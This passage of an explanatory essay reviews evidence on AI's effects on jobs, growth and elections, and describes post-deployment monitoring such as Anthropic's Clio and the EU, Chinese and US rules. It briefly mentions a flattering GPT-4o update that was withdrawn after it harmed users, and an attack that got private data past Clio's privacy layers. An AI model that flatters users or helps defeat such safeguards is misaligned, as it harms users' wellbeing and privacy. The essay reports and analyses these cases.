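Frank and colleagues make a strong case that ChatGPT did not start the decline. They have weaker evidence about why it has continued, because their unemployment records end in October 2025 and their data on first jobs end in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had only returned to their relative position before the pandemic, and that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Both accounts could be right if higher interest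 rates caused the early weakness and AI added to it later.

Other data are consistent with a small effect on hiring, or none. Anthropic's researchers found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers, although they could have detected a relative increase of about one percentage point. They did find that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% compared with 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada, as Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring had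 also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

A Brookings review finds the evidence inconclusive and advises against relying on companies' own explanations, since a chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to having hired too many people. Records of which firms adopted AI, linked to data on their workers, would help more than further exposure scores. Even these records would not establish AI's effect on hiring, because firms that adopt early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

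### Why growth forecasts diverge

Exposure scores also feed into forecasts of economic growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He started from an estimate, based on Eloundou and colleagues' scores, that about 20% of tasks are exposed. Another study suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments implied savings of about 27% on labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs once capital is included. Multiplying the two shares gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

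In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different readings of the evidence and estimated gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The lowest estimate is essentially Acemoglu's result. The median adds up to about 7% over ten years, roughly ten times the gain from the lowest estimate.

The gap is so wide because the formula multiplies several uncertain numbers. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, Acemoglu's figures would give about 2.9%. The share they can profitably automate depends on how quickly they reorganise their work, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect to determine the pace of change.

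Some researchers think the formula leaves out the largest effects, because it counts savings on existing tasks but not new products or faster scientific research. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered AI that could replace human labour across most of the economy. Companies could then add workers by building more computers, and the extra output would pay for even more. Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that growth could become about ten times faster, but thought high confidence was unwarranted because regulation or physical bottlenecks might prevent it. Acemoglu was estimating the ten-year effect of AI on tasks it could already speed up, so much of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

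Recent forecasts of AI progress and revenue have generally been too cautious. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

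These results weaken the case for low growth forecasts that are based on AI improving slowly. They do not show that forecasts of social or economic impact were also too low. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, and revenue measures what customers pay for it, which may be more or less than it adds to their output.

Growth has changed little so far. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of this comes from spending on AI and spending by people whose shares have gained value. Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, were forecasting productivity, and Furman considers the productivity gains so far "debatable and not large". Small gains at this stage are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with a slow start followed by rapid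 growth.

### Elections

Predictions about elections can be checked sooner because elections happen on known dates. In January 2024, with votes due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It warned that AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce and that these fakes could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments.

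Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already disagreed in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false content was already plentiful and that its influence is limited because few people want it. They expected better fakes to add little, since people could already make persuasive ones with ordinary tools. They also doubted that personalized messages would make much difference, because there was little evidence that political targeting works well and the messages would still have to reach the right people.

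Later reviews mostly supported them. In *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by the magazine WIRED. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election, but it did find that deceptive AI content had inflamed political debate and amplified other disinformation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay again concluded that the fears had been exaggerated, although they were in effect assessing their own forecast.

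The reviews show that the predicted flood of decisive fakes did not occur in 2024, but they provide less evidence about small effects. WIRED's collection contains only cases that somebody noticed, and no one could observe the same election without AI. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point could decide a close race and still be nearly impossible to detect in the results.

AI content had become common by the US midterms of November 2026. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count Nieman Lab reported that month. Some advertisements used AI for ordinary stock footage, while others fabricated a candidate's speech. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose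 it, Fortune reported that month.

A forecast that AI-generated material would spread through politics has therefore come true, two years later than many people feared. Spending figures cannot show whether it changed votes. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress by wide margins. The advertisements may have had no effect, or the Republicans might have lost by more without them. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments cannot show this either, because they tested conversations rather than advertisements.

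Voters also consulted chatbots. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In a test of seven chatbots reported by NPR, 14% of the October answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated. Someone given a wrong deadline could miss the chance to vote without changing their opinion of any candidate, but the test did not measure how many people acted on such answers.

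## What monitoring after deployment shows, and how the rules combine both

Once a chatbot is public, its developer holds the conversations and can see what people do with it, whereas pollsters have to ask voters whether they consult chatbots. OpenAI treats the chance to observe real use as a reason to release systems in steps, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

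The policy grew out of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared misuse, so it first published only a small version, then larger ones, and finally the full model that November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now calls the worry misplaced but credits the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

OpenAI's first reason for the policy is that laboratories cannot foresee everything. Altman expects models' behaviour to become harder to predict as they improve, so the company has to learn from how they interact with the world. Its second reason is that society needs time to adapt. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that gradual change lets people and institutions experience the benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are relatively low.

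Both reasons assume fairly smooth progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers would then learn little from earlier systems, and the best they could do was practise caution. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning something from each one about the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects to the assumption of smooth progress. If a model can suddenly do something its predecessor could not, experience with the predecessor is a poor guide to the new model.

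OpenAI has asked for more checks before release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Both proposals mainly concern keeping control of powerful models. OpenAI still expects to learn about effects on work or wellbeing largely from use, although Altman accepts that developers may sometimes have to solve serious societal problems before going further.

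One objection is that users bear the risk while the company learns. Altman (2025) acknowledged in *The Gentle Singularity* that a small misalignment can do great damage when hundreds of millions of people use the system. Releasing in steps exposes fewer people at first, but small trials miss rare harms. If a system seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would probably find no cases, while 700 million users would include about 7,000. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people who received the flattering GPT-4o update were not asked whether they wanted to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death.

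A developer also cannot undo every step. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but it could not have recalled GPT-2's weights once they were public. As Collingridge warned, even when a developer can withdraw a product, doing so becomes hard once institutions depend on it.

Finally, the developer that judges whether the evidence supports a release also earns money from it. The Decoder described Altman's principles as also serving to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability quoted by Fortune, takes the removal of safety language from OpenAI's mission statement as evidence that the company puts profit first. This commercial motive gives outsiders good reason to want to see what the company learns, though it doesn't make the case for iterative deployment wrong.

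### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers have their own difficulties in learning from use. Conversations contain private information, and there are far too many for people to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has AI models do the reading. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from their landlord and asks for help with a reply. Clio processes the conversation in four steps:

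1. A model records a few attributes of the conversation, such as its language and the task, here perhaps "drafting a reply to a landlord".
2. Clio converts each task description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups the ones that lie close together.
3. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and a short summary, such as "letters about housing disputes".
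4. Clio sorts thousands of groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to the details.

Clio applies four layers of privacy protection before analysts see any results. It tells the first model to leave out private information, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, repeats the privacy instruction when a model writes the summaries, and uses another model to remove any group whose summary still reveals something private.

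Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) independently tested a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* and found that a determined attacker could still get private information past its layered protections.

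The system has found things that a test before release could not have. For example, Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation might have looked harmless by itself, and the abuse was visible only as a pattern across accounts. Monitoring 100,000 conversations this way costs only about $49.

### The Economic Index

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts, including which task from the O\*NET database the conversation best matches. Anthropic then assigns the task to the occupation that usually performs it, so a request to debug a program counts towards computer programmers. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 different work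 tasks in data from November 2025, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations.

This method classifies the task, not the person, so when a manager writes a program with Claude, the index counts it as programming. Managers made up 23% of respondents to a survey in Anthropic's June 2026 report, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things.

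The previous edition, published in March, covered one million conversations from a single week in February. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day over a period including the US tax deadline in April and all of May. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%). People delegated more when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Writing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary chat, but only a single instruction in Claude Code.

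Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of each respondent's sessions from mid-May to early June 2026. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. Respondents who most often delegated whole tasks to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, or people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

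### What records of use leave out

Counting how people use a system does not establish how it affects them. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude, most commonly for data analysis. But the scientists surveyed thought that developing ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. In the Economic Index survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, but Anthropic accepts that people can lose skills while believing they are learning.

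Claude's users also differ from the wider population. Computing jobs are about as over-represented in the survey as in the conversations, and only 12% of respondents were women. Clio's original study left out business customers. The index includes businesses that connect their software to Claude directly through Anthropic, but not those that use it through another company's cloud service. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with rival chatbots.

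There is no central record of how people use models on their own computers. This unrecorded use probably differs from recorded use, because someone planning a fraud or asking an embarrassing medical question has more reason than most to avoid a company's servers. A fall in recorded misuse could mean that misuse has become rarer or that it has moved elsewhere.

The hardest thing to find out is what would have happened without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is trying to estimate how much time Claude Code saves. It was one of three outside groups that each analysed about 250,000 conversations in a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026. METR takes Claude's own guess of how long a task would have taken without AI and compares it with how long the task actually took. These guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but they could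 still be consistently too high or too low. If a task takes 40 minutes with AI and Claude correctly guesses that it would have taken 60 without, the saving is 20 minutes. Doubling all of Claude's guesses would leave the correlation unchanged but raise the apparent saving on this task to 80 minutes.

A company could get a better comparison from a long A/B test on randomly chosen users. That would work for effects on individuals, such as time saved or loneliness, but less well for effects that spread to everyone, such as a fall in hiring across an industry.

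In the pilot, Anthropic could review the outside groups' work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules, but could not otherwise influence the findings. A Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo, which was more than earlier research had suggested. However, the results depend on how researchers word their questions to Claude, and nobody can check the answers against the original conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

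### Monitoring beyond one company

Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop propose in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments do more to connect information about where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and impacts follow. For example, a hospital's records might reveal a rise in prescribing errors, and a register of deployments might show that the hospital had recently introduced an AI tool. Investigators would need both sources to identify the tool as a possible cause.

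Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose disclosure that would help build such a register. Companies that supply models would disclose whom they supply, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study the effects. Companies that build applications would evaluate them, because they are closer to the people affected.

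*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats the auditing of deployed systems as a statistical problem. An auditor sets a limit, for example on how much error rates may differ between two groups, and then keeps estimating, from incomplete and noisy data, the risk that the system is exceeding it. The paper draws on a NIST report that divides monitoring after deployment into six categories: whether the system works, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, its security, its compliance with the law, and its large-scale impacts.

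The statistical approach works best for categories in which people can agree on a limit, though even then they may disagree about which limit matters. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that, in the same data, a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. For large-scale impacts such as declining trust in news, nobody has yet defined a limit precise enough to monitor.

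In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds think that monitoring of this kind will come too late for the police. They observe that developers of a single-purpose tool have to define its task and measure its errors to build it, whereas an officer can create a new use for a general-purpose model by writing a prompt. New uses will therefore appear faster than anyone can evaluate them. By the time evidence is available, the force will have spent the money, staff will depend on the tool, and politicians will have promised savings.

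They recommend that police forces prefer single-purpose tools where available and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods and findings for specific policing tasks. An independent body would decide when a force could go ahead. They reject an exemption for "low-stakes" uses because a supervisor may later read a routine incident summary when deciding whether a child is at risk.

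Clio suggests that Relins and Birks are only partly right about the pace. A police force could easily count how often officers ask a model to summarise witness statements, however many new uses appear. Finding out whether a summary left out a sign of abuse would still take a lot of work, because someone has to read the original statement. Their argument is strong for this second kind of evidence, which is the kind they want.

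During a pause, researchers would still need a way to gather evidence. They could test a model on closed cases, where they know what happened, but they couldn't learn from those whether a tired officer on a night shift will check the summary. That would take a limited trial with real officers, which is itself a small deployment. The main difference from OpenAI's approach is that an independent body, rather than the supplier, would decide when to widen access. A pause is more practical for a police force, which can forbid its staff to use a tool, than for a government whose citizens already use chatbots every week.

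### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers both before and after deployment. The heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code sends the European Commission a report on risks when it releases a model, and continues to monitor the model afterwards. If the developer learns that the model was involved in someone's death, it must report this within 10 days.

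The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, is mainly a societal impact. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but they have considerable freedom to decide which are serious enough to pursue.

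Raman and colleagues criticise the Act and the Code for focusing on acute risks and serious incidents at the expense of broader societal harms. Reporting duties also favour acute harms, because a developer can report a death or a security breach, but no single event marks when it becomes harder for young people to get a first job. The EU's rules therefore cover some societal impacts, but mostly by testing what a model can do.

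The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The Act's closest equivalent to a societal impact assessment does not apply yet. Before using a high-risk system, such as one used to decide who receives a benefit, public bodies and some companies will have to identify the people it is likely to affect and the harm it might do to their fundamental rights. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review.

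China puts more weight on approval before launch. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Technical requirements published in 2024 list 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

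These tests are capability evaluations in Weidinger and colleagues' sense. The Chinese government's purpose is partly societal, since it wants to prevent unrest, but the tests measure what the model writes, not how readers respond. After launch, companies must remove illegal content, correct the model and handle complaints. They must also take steps to prevent minors from becoming dependent on the service, an effect on people that the tests before launch do not measure.

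US federal guidance from NIST covers societal impacts more broadly, but it is voluntary, so a developer faces no penalty under it for testing only its model's outputs and not their effects on society. In the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST advises organisations to describe the setting in which they will use a system and its likely effects on individuals, communities and society, then to measure the risks and keep monitoring them after deployment. Relins and Birks criticise the framework for treating general-purpose AI as a minor variation on earlier systems. NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) partly addresses this criticism by adapting the framework to 12 risks, including over-reliance on AI, damage to the information people depend on, and environmental harm. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and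 climate change from the framework, which would narrow the societal impacts it covers.
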